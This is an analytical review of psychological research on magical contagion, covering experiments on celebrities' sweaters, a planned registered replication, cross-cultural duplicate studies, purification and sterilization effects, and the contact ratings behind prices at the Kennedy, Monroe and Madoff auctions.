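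This is odd because Nemeroff and Rozin consistently found negative contagion to be stronger than positive contagion. Perhaps people who call someone evil already have so little interest in the sweater that hearing he wore it can't reduce it much. But that does not explain why few of them wanted the sweater even when he had not worn it, or why contact clearly made it less pleasant to wear.

Resale explains the pattern better. Someone considering buying a murderer's sweater is probably thinking about reselling it, and it should sell for more if the murderer wore it. Contact would then make the sweater more unpleasant to wear but more profitable to own, so the two effects would partly cancel out when people are asked whether they would buy it. Demand strongly affects willingness to buy a despised person's sweater, which fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

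Resale also complicates the result for admired celebrities. A sweater that George Clooney often wore should sell for more than one he never unwrapped, and participants surely know this, so learning about the contact may also have changed their estimates of demand. Chan and colleagues follow the 2011 paper in calling the market account circular, since it seems to amount to people paying more because people pay more. One reviewer of their plan, in a *Referee Report* from 2025, objected that beliefs about what other people will pay are a normal part of how markets in collectibles work. On this view, the account may be shallow, because it does not explain how the demand began, but it is not circular. The reviewer added that people's own valuations and their beliefs about the market often influence each other, which makes it hard to change only one in an experiment.

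The ratings of wearing help with this problem. Participants expected to enjoy wearing an admired celebrity's sweater more when the celebrity had often worn it, and a sweater doesn't become more comfortable or pleasant to wear because someone else would pay for it. Hygiene can't explain the result either, since a new sweater should then be nicer than one a stranger has sweated in. This is probably the paper's best evidence for positive contagion.

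This result is still not good evidence against association. The celebrity chose a favorite sweater again and again, and may have been photographed in it. A gift that nobody unwrapped hardly belonged to the celebrity at all. The favorite should therefore be a much stronger reminder of its owner, which should make it more pleasant if the owner is admired and less pleasant if he is despised. This is the reversal that Newman and colleagues found. They could have described an equally loved sweater that the celebrity never touched, such as one that hung framed above the piano for twenty years. If people cared about contact itself, they should still have preferred the sweater that the celebrity wore.

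The wording also leaves room for experimenter demand. After describing the favorite sweater, the instructions added that "this item has had a lot of physical contact with them". Participants could easily guess from this that contact was supposed to matter. That guess alone would not produce opposite changes for heroes and villains, because the expected direction is less obvious, but most people could work out the direction with a moment's thought.

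In later work, Newman and Bloom found that participants would pay less for an admired celebrity's sweater if it had been sterilized, but more for a disliked celebrity's, as Wilkinson reported for Scientific American. They also found that bidders at real auctions who liked the owner paid more for things like jewelry than for furniture. In *Transforming Celebrity Objects* (Marchak and Hall, 2017), people estimated what a celebrity's possession would be worth after its parts or material had changed. The possession kept its extra value only if the new version contained parts or material that the celebrity had directly touched.

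Marchak and Hall conclude that people think of essence as a residue on the object rather than as a germ that can spread to new parts. This is hard to reconcile with the cockroach experiments, in which people also disliked fresh juice that the insect had never touched. Either positive and negative contagion follow different rules, or the fresh juice just reminded people of the insect. The result with altered objects counts against a version of the association account in which only looks matter. But a collector who wanted the original material, with no thought of residue, would give the same answers.

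### People who are more sensitive to contagion

If a belief in contagion causes these effects, they should be larger in people who are more inclined to believe in contagion. At the end of Experiment 2, participants rated their agreement with three statements: that they would not drink their favorite soup, even if hungry, after someone had stirred it with a used but thoroughly washed flyswatter; that it would bother them to sleep in a nice hotel room where a man had died of a heart attack the night before; and that they would not take a bite of a friend's chocolate shaped like dog feces.

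The statements come from a questionnaire on disgust that Jonathan Haidt, Clark McCauley and Rozin published in 1994. Newman and colleagues report that people who scored higher were more strongly affected by the facts about contact. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) describe the finding in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, saying that sensitive people wanted the possessions of celebrities they admired more strongly and were also more averse to the possessions of celebrities they did not admire.

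All three statements are about being put off by something, and people who are easily disgusted should, if anything, be less keen on used clothing from anyone. If they are keener on Clooney's old sweater, the statements must measure more than disgust. A general tendency to think that contact leaves something behind would explain both results.

A more mundane explanation is that some people use the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. A person who strongly agrees about the flyswatter may also give extreme answers about sweaters, in whichever direction the question suggests. The statements also measure different things. Only the soup clearly involves contact, while the chocolate tests the law of similarity and the hotel room is mainly about death. Replacing the chocolate with something pleasant, such as a pen that a favorite author had used, would make the scale a better measure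 of contagion, but also more similar to the result it has to predict.

About 223 people read one of the facts about contact, or roughly 56 for each combination of owner and fact. That is a small sample for testing whether the difference between those groups depends on a person's score, and studies of this size often produce such patterns by accident. Chan and colleagues consider the analysis so complex that they will include the three statements without predicting anything about them.

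Experiment 3 used subliminal priming to try to trigger the idea of contagion instead of measuring people's tendency toward it. In subliminal priming, an experimenter shows people words or images too briefly for them to notice, to make a related idea more active in their minds. According to the paper's abstract, this priming changed how willing people were to buy celebrities' things. If the effect is real, it is unusual support, because participants who don't know they have seen anything can't be trying to please the experimenter.

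There is good reason to doubt that the effects in Experiment 3 are real. They were much weaker than those in the other two experiments, and most attempts to repeat experiments that prime people with social ideas have failed. Chan and colleagues leave Experiment 3 out for both reasons and suggest returning to it only if the other two replicate. Until someone repeats it, it adds almost nothing to the evidence for contagion.

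### The replication in progress

By July 2024 the 2011 paper had 388 citations, and Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication. Theirs is a Registered Report, so reviewers assess the plan before any data exist, and a plan that passes is promised acceptance whatever the results. This removes the usual temptation to look for an analysis that gives a positive result. Chambers granted this in-principle acceptance in May 2025, after two rounds of review.

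One reviewer, Saleh Shuqair, had recommended against going ahead because few papers have pursued celebrity contagion and he did not consider it an established theory. Chambers replied that the review could not consider the importance of a question. Shuqair's premise is fair, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a replication is worth more if researchers have cited the original finding hundreds of times without checking it.

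Chan and colleagues plan to recruit 1,200 Americans online, each of whom will complete both Experiment 1 and Experiment 2 in random order. They calculated that 344 people would be enough to find the smallest of the five main effects if the original estimates were right. But published effects tend to be too large, so they multiplied the larger original sample, 455, by two and a half and rounded up. They will count the replication as successful if both experiments give results in the original direction, and as mixed if only one does.

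The sample gives the replication a little less statistical power than it seems to. Only half of the 1,200 participants will read a fact about contact, but Chan and colleagues seem to have based their estimate of the smallest combined effect they could reliably detect on all 1,200. With 600 people, the study could still reliably detect an effect accounting for about 2% of the variation, much less than the original 7%. But only about 300 participants will provide data on the doubtful result for despised people. If contact accounts for 2% of the variation in these participants' willingness to buy, the replication has only about a 70% chance of finding a significant effect.

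The most informative addition is that participants in Experiment 1 will also rate how much they would like to meet the person over a video call. Because some researchers now argue that contagion does not require physical contact, Chan and colleagues added this question and expect the answers to resemble those about hugging. They would take that as a sign that contagion can work at a distance. But nothing can rub off on anyone during a video call, so a close resemblance would more naturally suggest that the question about hugging measures liking rather than contagion.

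Past replications allow a rough guess at the outcome. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018, with samples large enough to detect the original effects. Of the 274 attempts, 151 (55%) gave a significant result in the original pattern. The main results of the 2011 paper probably have better odds because their F values are large and some of them would be very surprising if false. For example, 1,200 Americans are very unlikely to prefer the watch of someone they consider incredibly immoral.

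A success in Experiment 1 would be weak evidence for contagion, because every account in the debate implies that people prefer the possessions of people they admire. The contact result in Experiment 2 is more informative. Its failure would remove the main questionnaire evidence that contact matters. Even if it held up, though, the association account could still explain the unopened box.

Chan and colleagues do not appear to have published any results by October 2026. The manuscript that reviewers assessed contains a full set of averages and charts, but these come from randomly generated answers that stand in for the real data.

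### Americans, Indians and the duplicating machine

The participants in all these studies were, or probably were, American. Gjersoe and colleagues wondered whether people elsewhere care as much about who owned an object. They suggested that Americans put more weight on the unique individual, while people in more collectivist countries, including India, put more weight on the group. If so, Indians should value an object's connection to one particular person less than Americans do.

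They recruited 241 adults in the two countries through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant imagined that physicists had built a machine that could copy any object exactly, and that an object with a known market value had been placed inside. For some participants, the object was a famous artist's painting worth $1 million or a sweater of President John F. Kennedy's worth $10,000. For others, it was a dinosaur bone or a moon rock, also worth $10,000, which people value for where or when it came from rather than for who touched it. Participants estimated the monetary value of the original and the copy on a slider from zero to the original's market price. They also rated how much they would like to own each one and whether it belonged in a museum.

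Gjersoe and colleagues averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 100. The difference columns show how much more people valued the original than its duplicate.

| Object | US original | US copy | US difference | India original | India copy | India difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 49.1 | 10.8 |
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 12.9 |
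| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 73.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

Americans gave the original sweater a far higher score than the copy, but among Indians the difference was not significant. Indians preferred the original painting, but by a much smaller margin than Americans did. The two countries did not differ significantly on the bone or the rock.

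Using Kennedy was an obvious weakness, since Indian participants may not have known or cared much about him. In a second study, with 609 people, the sweater belonged to each participant's favorite living celebrity and every original was worth $10,000. Indians now valued the original sweater significantly more than the copy. The gap between original and copy was still larger among Americans for both the sweater and the painting, and the countries again did not differ on the bone or the rock. This study is more trustworthy than the first because it had more than twice as many participants and a better-chosen celebrity. It suggests that the effect exists in India but is weaker there.

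Much of the gap between the countries comes from Indians scoring the copies higher than Americans did. They scored the copied sweater about 20 points higher, which accounts for half of the gap for the sweater. Their higher score for the copied painting accounts for about three quarters of the gap for the painting. Gjersoe and colleagues describe Indians as valuing personal originals less, but it would be at least as accurate to say that they mind a perfect copy less.

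A simple contagion account does not easily explain these results. Gjersoe and colleagues cite evidence that beliefs about contamination are, if anything, stronger in India. Hindu children in India are more sensitive to contamination than American children. In a study of transplants from good and bad donors, Indian adults were concerned even about skin grafts and pacemakers, while Americans worried only about internal organs such as the heart. If people want a celebrity's sweater because they believe in contagion, those who believe in it more strongly should want the sweater more.

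A defender of contagion can reply that this evidence is mostly about contamination, and that positive contagion may be a separate matter. Ethnographers report that in Hindu India, contact with a higher caste does almost nothing to improve an object, which fits that reply. Gjersoe and colleagues instead argue that believing something of a person remains in an object is not enough to make people value it, and that they must also think the person's individuality is worth having. That seems plausible, but the researchers compared two countries that differ in many ways and did not measure their participants' individualism.

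Americans valued the original dinosaur bone 40 points above a perfect copy, and the original moon rock 31 points above one, although neither object owes its value to a person. They valued Kennedy's sweater 50 points above its copy. Much of the extra value people place on an original may therefore have nothing to do with anyone's essence, and contagion may only need to explain the rest. The objects differ too much to measure contagion's share by subtracting one number from another, but an experiment that finds a premium for a celebrity's sweater over a duplicate does not show that the celebrity's touch accounts for all of it.

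Gjersoe and colleagues worried most about currency. Everyone answered in dollars, and a dollar buys much more in India, so a gap of a few thousand dollars between an original and a copy may have seemed larger to Indian participants than to American ones. They chose dollars because earlier research had found that people answering in their local currency settle on the same round numbers regardless of what the currency is worth. They argue that a currency effect should also have appeared for the bone and the rock, and that the answers about owning the object and putting it in a museum, which involve no money, closely followed the money estimates.

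The first of these defenses is fairly convincing. The second applies only to the smaller study, because the larger one asked only about money. Price also has a different problem, because participants asked what something is worth may report what they think it would sell for. Darren Julien, who founded one of the largest auction houses for celebrity memorabilia, told the researchers that interest in such objects is still weaker in Eastern countries than in the United States. An Indian participant who put a low premium on a celebrity's sweater may have been describing the market accurately, regardless of how he would have felt about wearing it.

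## Sterilization, washing and other attempts to remove the effect

Researchers can try to learn what people think has happened to a touched object by asking what would undo the change, which asking about its worth does not reveal. If people think a sweater holds a material essence of its wearer, washing should remove the effect, but if it merely reminds them of the wearer, the effect should weaken only if the sweater looks different. People could also think the essence is in the wool where soap can't reach it, in which case washing the sweater or changing its appearance may not help.

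Nemeroff and Rozin used this reasoning in an interview study published in 1994 and summarized in their chapter for Rosengren and colleagues. They compared participants' answers with five models of what makes a touched sweater different. The right-hand column gives the treatment each model most naturally implies.

| Model | What makes the sweater different | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Germ | Something alive, such as a virus | Sterilizing it |
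| Residue | Lifeless traces, such as sweat | Washing it |
| Association | It brings the source to mind | Changing how it looks |
| Symbolic interaction | Wearing it would express something, such as support for Hitler | Changing what wearing it would express |
| Spiritual essence | It holds the source's "soul-stuff" or "vibes" | Contact with someone of the opposite character |

Nemeroff and Rozin call the germ and residue models physical and the other three nonphysical. This grouping is awkward for deciding between contagion and its rivals, because the nonphysical models include both. The association model is the same as the association account, and the symbolic model is close to the reputation account. Only the germ, residue and spiritual essence models involve something passing into the sweater.

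### Which treatments people expected to work

The 36 participants imagined a sweater and other objects coming into contact with sources that included a lover, a good person, an enemy, an evil person, an illness (hepatitis or AIDS) and dog feces. They then rated how they would feel about wearing the sweater after different treatments. Some treatments were physical, such as sterilizing it, some were symbolic, such as unraveling or gashing it, and some were spiritual, such as having Mother Teresa wear Hitler's sweater so that her influence would cancel his.

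For illness and feces, the residue model fit the answers best on average, and participants expected washing to work well. For people, both good and bad, the nonphysical models fit better. Participants thought washing would do much less and contact with a source of the opposite kind would work best. Stavrova and colleagues note that no treatment, not even burning the object, removed an aversion completely.

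The result for illness and feces is weak evidence about magic, because both can leave real traces that washing removes. It is reasonable to feel better about a soiled sweater after a hot wash. The enemy and the evil person are better tests because they need not leave anything harmful behind. Washing mostly failed in those cases, which the association account also predicts.

Fedotova and Rozin argue against association as the explanation partly because people can unlearn associations. Pairing an object with something pleasant (counterconditioning) should weaken its link to something unpleasant, yet aversions to touched objects often seem permanent. But putting Hitler's sweater on Mother Teresa is a good example of counterconditioning, and participants thought contact of this kind would work best. Their answer is consistent both with a belief that a good spiritual essence can cancel a bad one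 and with association, since the sweater would now bring Mother Teresa to mind as well.

Some purification rituals are harder to explain as changes in what an object calls to mind. Nemeroff and Rozin mention that Hindus in India use products of the cow, including its urine and dung, as purifiers. On a residue model, dung should make anything dirtier. The cow's sacred status seems to matter more than the physical properties of its products. But this is an explicit religious teaching, and it doesn't follow that American students have a similar theory about sweaters.

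About two thirds of the 36 participants followed the average pattern, treating the essence as material for illness and spiritual for people. One sixth treated it as spiritual for every source, and another sixth as material for every source. These proportions are rough, since a sixth is only six people. Still, the six who expected physical treatments to work on every source may be the best evidence in the study for a belief in contagion, because the association account gives no reason to think that soap would help with an evil man's sweater. But most people prefer used clothes clean, so to be sure, one would need to know how much these six thought washing would improve an ordinary stranger's sweater.

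*Magical contagion beliefs operate in reactions of Americans to COVID-19* (2023) reports a June 2020 study that gave American adults scenarios involving exposure to live virus. A majority were insensitive to sterilization, which the paper labels "spiritual essence". Yet most participants in 1994 thought they could wash away the effect when its source was illness. A simpler explanation is that, a few months into the pandemic, many people did not trust sterilization to work. Their ratings would look the same as those of people who believed in an essence that sterilization cannot remove.

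Recycled water raises the same problem on a larger scale. Treatment plants can now turn wastewater directly into drinking water, but opponents call the process "toilet to tap". *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in five metropolitan areas and a smaller group of undergraduates. The researchers think the resistance is largely psychological. Fedotova and Rozin point out that a person may know the water is chemically indistinguishable from spring water and still be unable to stop thinking of sewage. Further purification would not remove that association. Other people may doubt that the plant works as well as the engineers claim.

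Outside the laboratory, people sometimes destroy an object instead of cleaning it. Fedotova and Rozin cite cases in which people demolished houses where gruesome murders had taken place, then removed and crushed the rubble. Demolition alone would have removed the neighbors' reminder of the murder, but crushing the rubble also left nothing for souvenir hunters, so it doesn't show that anyone thought there was evil in the bricks.

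Much more often, people deal with contact by not thinking about it. Strangers have touched every coin and doorknob, but Nemeroff and Rozin observe that most Americans pay no attention to this. They call this framing, and note that it varies between countries. For example, Japanese families traditionally share bath water, which Americans find offensive, while most Japanese care far more than Americans about the dirt that shoes bring into a house. If contagion effects depend so much on attention, thinking about the source clearly matters. This doesn't rule out a belief in essence, because people also ignore real germs on doorknobs until something reminds them.

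### Laundered sweaters and the fear of AIDS

Rozin, Markwith and Nemeroff (1992), who wanted to explain why people overreact to contact that could not infect them, found that participants gave low ratings to washed sweaters that people with AIDS had worn. *Head versus heart* gives a heat-sterilized version of the sweater as another example of magical contagion. In a related study, 43% of participants said they would not feel comfortable touching any part of the body of a person with AIDS, although they were comparing each part with the same part of a healthy stranger's body.

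Some of this reluctance may come from a factual mistake about the virus rather than from magical thinking. Nemeroff and Rozin suggest that people expect a cause to resemble its effects. AIDS was then incurable and lethal, so people may have pictured HIV as equally hard to destroy, although it is fragile outside the body. Someone who overestimated the virus would reasonably doubt that a washing machine could kill it.

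A 1994 study by Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Clark McCauley helps with this problem by separating the possible reasons for the reaction. A man with AIDS may put people off because he is a stranger, he is ill, something terrible has happened to him, or they disapprove of how they think he caught the disease. The researchers asked about sweaters whose previous wearers differed in these respects. According to *Chapter 10*, college students and their parents rated how much they would like to wear a male stranger's sweater after it had been washed.

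Many participants preferred a new sweater to an otherwise identical one that a healthy stranger had worn briefly. Almost everyone reacted more negatively after learning something bad about the wearer. An hour's wear was enough to cause a strong aversion, whether the man had tuberculosis, had lost a leg or was a convicted murderer.

The man who had lost a leg is the most useful case. An amputation isn't infectious and he had done nothing wrong, so neither fear of infection nor moral disapproval explains why people would avoid his clean sweater. Some of the aversion to the AIDS sweater therefore probably had nothing to do with the virus either. The case is weaker evidence for contagion, because the sweater is also a reminder of a terrible accident, which many people would prefer not to think about.

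People who were especially averse to the murderer's sweater also tended to be averse to those of the amputee and the man with tuberculosis. Nemeroff and Rozin infer that moral and physical shortcomings share a "negative core". They may be right, but a person who dislikes all secondhand clothing would also rate all three sweaters low. Subtracting each person's rating of the healthy stranger's sweater would better show whether the three reactions share anything more specific.

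The study shows that some aversion remains after washing, but not how much washing removes, because no participants rated the previous wearers' sweaters unwashed.

### Bidding on a sterilized sweater

Newman and Bloom did make that kind of comparison, measured in money. Their 2014 paper, *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, combined auction records with an experiment on an imaginary sweater. Some of the 435 participants imagined a sweater that had belonged to a famous person they admired, and others imagined one that had belonged to a famous person they despised. Participants said how much they would bid and then, according to domain-b's *Celebrity touch raises auction prices* (2014), whether certain changes would alter the bid.

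In the first of three changes, professionals sterilized the sweater before the buyer received it. In the second, the buyer could never resell it. In the third, the sweater would be moved to the auction house, so other people would handle it on the way. The table applies the percentages reported by Smithsonian Magazine to someone who would have bid $100 for the unchanged sweater.

| Change | Admired celebrity | Despised celebrity |
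|---|---|---|
| Sterilized | $85.50 | $117.20 |
| Never to be resold | $91.10 | a similar fall |
| Handled by others | almost no change | $109.40 |

The paper's abstract confirms that sterilization lowered bids in one case and raised them in the other, but gives no percentages. domain-b reports the two effects as 14% and 17%. If each participant judged only one of the changes, as Smithsonian Magazine's description suggests, each figure comes from roughly 70 people at most.

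A bidder who offers $85.50 for a sterilized sweater, down from $100 for an unsterilized one, still wants it very much. The bids alone do not show how much of the value added by the celebrity was lost, because that depends on what the same person would pay for an ordinary used sweater. If that is $20, the celebrity added $80 to the original bid, and sterilization removed $14.50 of it, or about 18%. If it is $50, sterilization removed 29% of the added value. Sterilization removed all of it only if the bidder would pay $85.50 for an ordinary sweater, which is hard to believe.

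Most of the premium therefore seems to remain after cleaning. It also remains under the ban on resale, which lowered the bid by only $8.90. Applying both reductions to the same sweater would leave a bid of about $78, if neither changes the effect of the other. The remaining premium may come from association, from the sweater's place in history, or from an essence that participants do not think sterilization can remove.

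Smithsonian Magazine infers from the two reductions that people valued the celebrity's essence more than the sweater's monetary value. The reductions don't establish this, because someone who hopes to resell the sweater will also bid less after sterilization if they expect other fans to want it less. Part of the $14.50 may therefore reflect a lower expected resale price. Newman and Bloom could have tested this by sterilizing a sweater that the buyer had already agreed never to sell. If the bid still fell by about 14.5%, resale could not be the reason.

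People presumably bid less for a despised celebrity's sweater to begin with, so it is also risky to conclude from the 17.2% rise and the 14.5% fall that sterilization matters more for villains. If someone would pay only $10 for a villain's sweater, a 17.2% rise adds $1.72, while a 14.5% fall takes $14.50 off a $100 bid for an admired celebrity's sweater.

The effect of handling is the strangest result. A trip to an auction house should not remove a material essence, and if contact is permanent, a few porters should not be able to undo it. Yet handling raised bids for the despised celebrity's sweater, and the increase was more than half as large as the one from sterilization. In the 1994 interviews, moral taint had been very difficult to erase. Perhaps the porters' contact partly replaced the villain's, but then it should also have diluted an admired celebrity's contact, and it barely did.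 People reluctant to bid on a villain's sweater may welcome almost any news that makes it seem less connected to him. With so few participants behind each figure, the 9.4% could also be partly chance.

### What else sterilization changes

The experiment's best feature is that the same treatment raised some bids and lowered others. Neither hygiene nor damage to the wool can explain both results by itself, because better hygiene would make any used sweater more attractive and damage would make any sweater less attractive.

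The combined effect of hygiene and damage might be small. Suppose that together they change every bid by the same percentage *c*, and that removing the celebrity's traces changes it by a further *e*, downward for an admired person and upward for a despised one. Then *c* − *e* = −14.5 for the admired person's sweater and *c* + *e* = 17.2 for the despised person's, so *c* is about 1.4 and *e* about 15.9. On these assumptions, nearly all of the change depends on whose sweater it is. It is doubtful that *e* is equally large for both, though, because the original bids were probably very different.

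Scent could explain why sterilizing a sweater has opposite effects depending on who owned it. A worn sweater may smell of its owner and hold their hair and skin. A fan might enjoy these traces, while someone who loathes the owner would want them gone. Neither reaction requires belief in an invisible essence, because the traces are real substances. To test the scent explanation, the experimenters could have described a sweater that had hung in a museum case for thirty years and no longer smelled of anyone, then asked whether sterilizing it would change the bid.

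Sterilization may also seem disrespectful. Disinfecting Marilyn Monroe's sweater treats her as a source of dirt, and an admirer may dislike that as they would an insult to her. Disinfecting a fraudster's sweater might be satisfying. This explanation fits the symbolic model, in which the act matters for what it expresses. It would be easy to test by telling participants that the celebrity had always had the sweater cleaned after wearing it, because cleaning would then be part of how she treated her own clothes.

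Collectors also have reason to dislike cleaning because it can remove evidence of an object's provenance. Authenticators identified Babe Ruth's jersey by small physical details, and much of the interest in such an object lies in its stains and wear. Losing these details is unlikely to explain the higher bids for villains' sweaters, but it could account for some of the fall in bids for admired celebrities' sweaters.

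Experimenter demand is a problem here too. People rarely think about sterilizing a film star's sweater, and asking whether it would change their bid suggests that it might. On the other hand, *Head versus heart* found that people express less magical concern when they have to name a sum, so bids may understate how strongly participants felt, though the bids here were hypothetical.

### Worn, cleaned and never worn

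Replacing the touched material is a more drastic treatment than cleaning it. Marchak and Hall's *Transforming Celebrity Objects* found that the extra value of a celebrity's possession depended on keeping the parts the celebrity had touched, and suggests that this finding could help people preserve the value of historically important objects. For instance, a museum might lose more value by replacing the worn handle of a famous person's tool than by replacing a part nobody had touched.

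Marchak and Hall's comparison of essence to a residue seems to conflict with the 1994 interviews, where the nonphysical models fit better for every positive source. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the 2017 study tested whether essence stays where the person put it, while Nemeroff and Rozin tested whether washing removes it. People could think of essence as something that stays in the original wool but mostly does not wash out. That would also fit the modest effect of sterilization on bids, although such an essence would have few of the properties of a residue.

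The sterilized sweater comes from the 2014 paper, though some popular summaries credit it to Newman and colleagues. In their 2011 experiments, the sweater with little contact was a gift that the celebrity had left in an unopened box, and Chan and colleagues kept that comparison in their replication. The unopened box changes the sweater's provenance, because the celebrity never wore it, while sterilization preserves the provenance and removes only what wearing might have left behind. Someone who cares about the historical fact of contact should therefore value the boxed sweater less than a worn one, but sterilizing the worn one should make little difference to them.

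We can't tell from the two results how much each of these matters, because the 2011 participants rated their willingness to buy, while the 2014 participants made bids. An experiment could ask the same people to bid on three sweaters from one admired celebrity: one worn often, one worn just as often and then sterilized, and one never unpacked. If bids for the sterilized sweater were nearly as high as for the unsterilized worn one, and far higher than for the one never unpacked, most of the value of contact would come from the fact that the celebrity had worn the sweater.

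## Prices at auctions and behaviour in shops

Bidders at an estate auction have to pay, unlike people who bid on an imaginary sweater, and some have paid extraordinary sums for ordinary things. In 1996 Sotheby's sold belongings of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, President Kennedy's widow, who had died two years earlier. The 1,301 lots brought in $34.5 million, seven times the presale estimate according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Her fake pearls, valued at $500 to $700, sold for $211,500. Two lots of the president's golf clubs sold for a total of $1.2 million, against an estimate of $1,400 to $1,800. A tape measure sold for $48,875, according to Newman and colleagues.

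The pearls are a useful case because imitation pearls are worth little to anyone who doesn't care whose they were. Sotheby's estimate was presumably close to the price of a similar string with no history, so nearly all of the $211,500 was for provenance. The price doesn't show which part of the provenance the buyer wanted. Onassis had worn the pearls against her skin, but they also appear in a famous White House photograph of her son playing with them. When her daughter Caroline sold more of the family's things in 2005, she wrote in the catalog that she hoped they would "bring a new set of memories", which sounds more like association than essence.

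### Guessing who touched what

If buyers want contact, things an owner handled a lot should beat their estimates by more than things that merely stood in the house. Newman and Bloom tested this across whole sales in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, which also contains the sterilized sweater experiment. They used 1,297 Kennedy lots (probably almost all of the 1,301 in the 1996 sale), 288 of Marilyn Monroe's, and 489 that had belonged to Bernard Madoff, who ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, and his wife Ruth.

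Auction houses rarely know how often an owner touched an object, so Newman and Bloom asked three people who did not know the hypothesis to rate, from 1 to 8, how much contact each object had probably had with its owner. Smithsonian Magazine gives the example of a fork, which Kennedy would have handled often, and a wall decoration, which he probably would not have. The researchers then compared the ratings with how far each final price exceeded the auction house's estimate.

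Kennedy's and Monroe's possessions sold for more relative to their estimates when they had higher contact ratings, and the relationship was statistically significant. Bernard Madoff's possessions showed the opposite trend, although Smithsonian Magazine calls it slight. Contact made no difference to the prices of Ruth Madoff's possessions, which domain-b attributes to people viewing her neither positively nor negatively.

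Newman told the Yale Daily News (2014) that it was "surprising or exciting" to find similar effects in real auctions after so many laboratory studies. Matthew Hutson, a science journalist who has written a book on magical thinking, had expected contact to lower the prices of Madoff's things, and raise the prices of Kennedy's, by more than it did.

The Madoff result is less surprising because auction prices depend on the few keenest bidders. Dobnik (2010), in *Texas-Based Gaston & Sheehan Sells Spoils of Bernard Madoff's Lavish Life*, mentions that one Madoff sale included his used shoes. If 97 of 100 people looking at those shoes would refuse to touch them, the other three could still bid the price up. Disgust would lower the price only if it put them off too. Auctions should therefore show positive contagion more clearly than negative contagion, whatever most people feel. The weak Madoff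 trend is no reason to doubt Nemeroff and Rozin's ratings, in which negative contagion was stronger than positive contagion.

The contact ratings are three people's guesses, so they are bound to contain mistakes. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real relationship rather than create one, but mistakes that follow a pattern could create one. Raters may have assumed a lot of contact whenever an object seemed personal, and a personal object also brings its owner to mind more easily than a bookcase does. In the Kennedy sale it is also unclear whose contact counts, because Kennedy died in 1963 and his widow could have gone on using a shared object for three decades. The buyer of the pearls, for example, can't have been paying for much contact with the president.

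### What the estimate controls for

A diamond ring costs more than a fork whoever owned it, but comparing each price with its estimate accounts for this, because the estimate already reflects the type of object and its age, maker and condition. Hutson remarked that the auction houses consistently misjudged the final bids. That may help the analysis, since an estimate that ignores the celebrity is close to the value of a duplicate.

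But dividing by the estimate does not control for other reasons why a famous owner adds more to the price of one kind of object than another. Objects with high contact ratings tend to be small and personal, while those with low ratings include decorations and furniture. Wilkinson used jewelry and furniture to sum up the result, but they differ in much more than contact. A fork is easier to take home, display and resell than a sideboard. People may also have seen photographs of the owner wearing a necklace, but few will have seen the sideboard. Any of these differences could make small, personal objects exceed their estimates by more than furniture does.

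Dividing sale prices by estimates can even create a false relationship between how much an object was handled and how much value its owner added. Suppose fans add $2,000 to the normal price of anything Kennedy owned, whether or not he touched it. A fork estimated at $50 then sells for $2,050, or 41 times its estimate, while a sideboard estimated at $4,000 sells for $6,000, or 1.5 times. If heavily handled objects are cheaper on average, they will seem to gain more from their owner even though the premium is the same. The difference would disappear if the premium were measured in dollars.

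Reports of the Kennedy and Madoff sales show how large this problem could be. ArtfixDaily's *Bidders deem Madoff's stuff great holiday gifts, office decor* (2009) reports that the buoy sold for 50 times what the auctioneers expected, and the estimate in the table is based on that figure.

| Lot | Estimate | Price | Price as a multiple of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy's golf clubs (two lots) | $1,400–1,800 | $1.2 million | about 670–860 |
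| Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis's fake pearls | $500–700 | $211,500 | about 300–420 |
| Ring buoy from Madoff's yacht | about $150 | $7,500 | 50 |
| Ruth Madoff's engagement ring | at least $300,000 | $550,000 | at most 1.8 |

An engagement ring probably has more contact with its owner than almost anything else in a house, and a buoy on a yacht has very little. Yet the buoy sold for a far higher multiple of its estimate, because it was cheap to begin with. Reporters pick lots like these for their startling prices, so four of them can't establish a trend, but they show that the multiple can be much more closely related to the estimate than to contact.

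### One disgraced financier

The Madoff data are the best reply to these objections. If small, cheap, personal items always beat their estimates by more, they should have done so at Bernard Madoff's sale too, but they did not. His wife Ruth's belongings serve as a kind of control, because her jewelry is as portable as Monroe's but contact with her seems to have added nothing to its price. The contagion account predicts that the relationship between contact and price would vanish for her and reverse for him, which neither portability nor the greater ease of selling cheap items for many times their estimates can explain.

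This supports Newman and Bloom's interpretation, but the 2,074 lots came from only three households, and Bernard Madoff is the only widely disliked owner in the study. His sale may have been unusual for reasons unrelated to his touch. The buoy was painted with the words "Bullship, N.Y.", and ArtfixDaily reports that it was going to a hedge fund manager's office. It looks like it was bought as a joke or a conversation piece. Such objects are for display, so their owner may not have handled them much. If several of them sold very well, the relationship between contact and price would turn negative even if no bidder minded touching Madoff's belongings.

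A lack of admirers could have the same effect on the price of used shoes. Few people want a stranger's old shoes for practical reasons, so a bidder who isn't a fan has little reason to want them. Monroe has many fans. To separate dislike of Madoff from a lack of admirers, the analysis would need more owners, including some whom people loathe and some who are merely obscure.

The null result for Ruth Madoff also does not rule out an effect too small to detect in her share of the lots. The trend for Bernard was slight, so the two results may not differ by much. And bidders may not have felt neutral about the wife of a man who had cheated thousands of clients.

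Smithsonian Magazine says that people preferred to pay less than an object's value if they imagined that Madoff had had contact with it. That claim is stronger than a negative trend supports, because a trend shows only that heavily handled things did worse than lightly handled ones, and both could still have sold above their estimates. Madoff's ownership clearly raised the price of the buoy, which would otherwise have been a $150 piece of boat equipment. The 2009 auction raised about $1 million for his victims, and some buyers may have paid extra to help them.

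### Objects above $10,000

Newman and Bloom found no relationship between contact and price above $10,000. Smithsonian Magazine takes this to mean that belief in contagion disappears when a purchase is big enough to count as an investment. That may be right, and it would be consistent with the market account, but the way the lots were grouped could produce the same result.

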